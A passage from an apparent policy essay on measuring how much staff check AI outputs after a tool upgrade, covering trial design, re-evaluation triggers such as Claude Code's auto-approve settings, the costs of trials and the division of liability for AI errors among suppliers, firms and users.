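| 70% | 15 | 33% |
| 65% (seen in the trial) | 17.5 | 14% |
| 60% | 20 | None |

Based on the model test alone, the firm could double its use of the tool without increasing harm. With the trial results included, it could increase use by only 14%. If the trial can only narrow the checking rate to between 60% and 70%, the true limit on the increase could be anywhere from zero to 33%, and a cautious firm would plan for the low end.

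If use grows by 50%, harm will rise to 26.25. The firm might still reasonably go ahead with the upgrade, because it would answer 50% more customers and each reply would be slightly less likely to be wrong than with the old tool. But it couldn't claim that the upgrade would reduce the total number of wrong replies. If it brought checking back to 80%, harm would be 15 even with the extra use.

### When to test again

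A change in use can be as important a reason for a new evaluation as a new model or safeguard. With a margin of 14%, the firm could decide in advance to re-evaluate once use has grown by 7%. It should also re-evaluate when staff start using the tool for work where mistakes are more serious, when someone changes a default setting such as auto-approve, or when the supplier announces a large safety improvement. Each comparison should be with the last full evaluation, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed.

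A fall in the share of planted mistakes that staff catch should also trigger a review, but the threshold has to allow for chance. If staff's true catch rate is 80%, the measured rate in a month with 140 planted mistakes will fall below 73% only about one time in 40. A threshold closer to 80% would cause more false alarms, and people might start to ignore them.

The way people use AI can change too fast for a yearly review to keep up. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would rise by 26 points in six months. Some responses can be automatic. For example, in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its safety check blocks three actions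 in a row or 20 in a session.

### Objections to these trials

Trials with people are expensive, and automated tests can be too. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a set of standard tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. A small firm can't run a four-group trial every time its supplier updates a tool. The supplier could run trials across many customers, but only for changes that affect a lot of people or could do serious harm. Between trials, the firm could plant a few mistakes and keep records of use.

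People may also behave unusually because a tool is new. Some of the Volvo drivers were careful with the automation at first and became distracted later. Other people might overuse a new tool for a few weeks and then lose interest. Staggered start dates help to separate this effect from lasting changes, but only if researchers keep measuring until the results stabilise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that some participants will have dropped out by then, perhaps because they were disappointed with the AI.

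Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people may act differently if they know someone is recording them. If all the groups became equally careful, comparing them could still show the effect of the new tool, though the trial would underestimate total harm. But if everyone caught nearly all the mistakes while being watched, the trial would miss any later drop in care. Watching people secretly would avoid this but invade their privacy. A fairer compromise is to ask staff to agree to occasional tests during the year without telling them when.

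Records of use can contain customers' medical or financial details, and an employer might use test scores to punish individuals. That would also make the scores less useful, because staff would concentrate on passing the test. Reporting results only for whole teams would help. But privacy protections also meant that Anthropic, in its study of agent use, couldn't inspect the underlying data to check Claude's judgements. It also couldn't see whether its business customers reviewed an agent's work later, so a developer's own records may miss some of the checking that customers do.

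A model may change before the trial ends. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed deal with this by keeping one version fixed for the study or by studying a phased release. A fixed version allows a clear comparison, but it may be out of date when the results arrive, and nobody should withhold an urgent security fix for a trial. A developer could instead keep a small, randomly chosen group one version behind. This would show how people respond to each update, but not the long-run effects of any single model.

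Evaluators are unlikely to see a disaster that happens once in ten million uses in a trial of a few thousand, but they can estimate how often people would let a dangerous action through. If users miss 35% of planted dangerous commands instead of 20%, the risk from such commands rises by 75%, however rare they are. This assumes that people would catch real dangerous commands as often as planted ones, and some disasters may not involve any step that a person gets to approve. When the harm would be irreversible, limiting what the AI can do is safer than relying on an estimate of how closely people will watch it.

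Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using AI to simulate users in situations too dangerous for volunteers, though they say the accuracy of such simulations still needs study. A simulated user's caution might decrease much more or less than a real user's, so researchers would first have to compare the two in a safer setting.

### Who should answer for foreseeable misuse?

Once a trial has shown that staff will catch only 65% of mistakes after an upgrade, neither the supplier nor the firm can claim that the extra wrong replies were unforeseeable. At present, most of the burden of oversight falls on users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that companies tell people to check what AI does but give them almost no means of doing it well. It argues that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should share the work of oversight.

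Something similar happened with cars. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the car industry at first focused on human error, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. As accidents kept rising, attention turned to how well cars protected people in a crash, which was the manufacturers' responsibility. Manufacturers then had to account for bad driving in their designs, though drivers remained responsible for it.

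The two-by-two trial suggests how to divide responsibility for AI errors. A supplier that falsely says its tool has improved should be held responsible for the 15 extra wrong replies that result. When the claim is true, responsibility for the 7.5 extra wrong replies depends more on the firm using the tool. The firm should be held responsible if it used the upgrade as a reason to give staff less time for checking. If staff had enough time but ignored clear instructions, they share the blame, although an employer that knows people tend to become less careful shouldn't rely on instructions alone. The supplier should still share responsibility if it could easily have prevented many of the mistakes, for example by marking the drafts most likely to be wrong.

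Deliberate misuse is different because a person who uses AI to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud. But a developer that released a model knowing that a common trick defeated its safeguards would share some responsibility for the resulting misuse.

Holding developers liable only for what they know would give them a reason not to find out more. A better rule would hold them liable for what a careful developer would have discovered, so that a company couldn't protect itself by never running a trial. But making developers pay for everything would create moral hazard among users. A customer who receives a wrong reply can't tell whether the supplier, the firm or an employee was careless, so the simplest arrangement would be for the customer to claim against the firm, and for the firm to recover the supplier's share.
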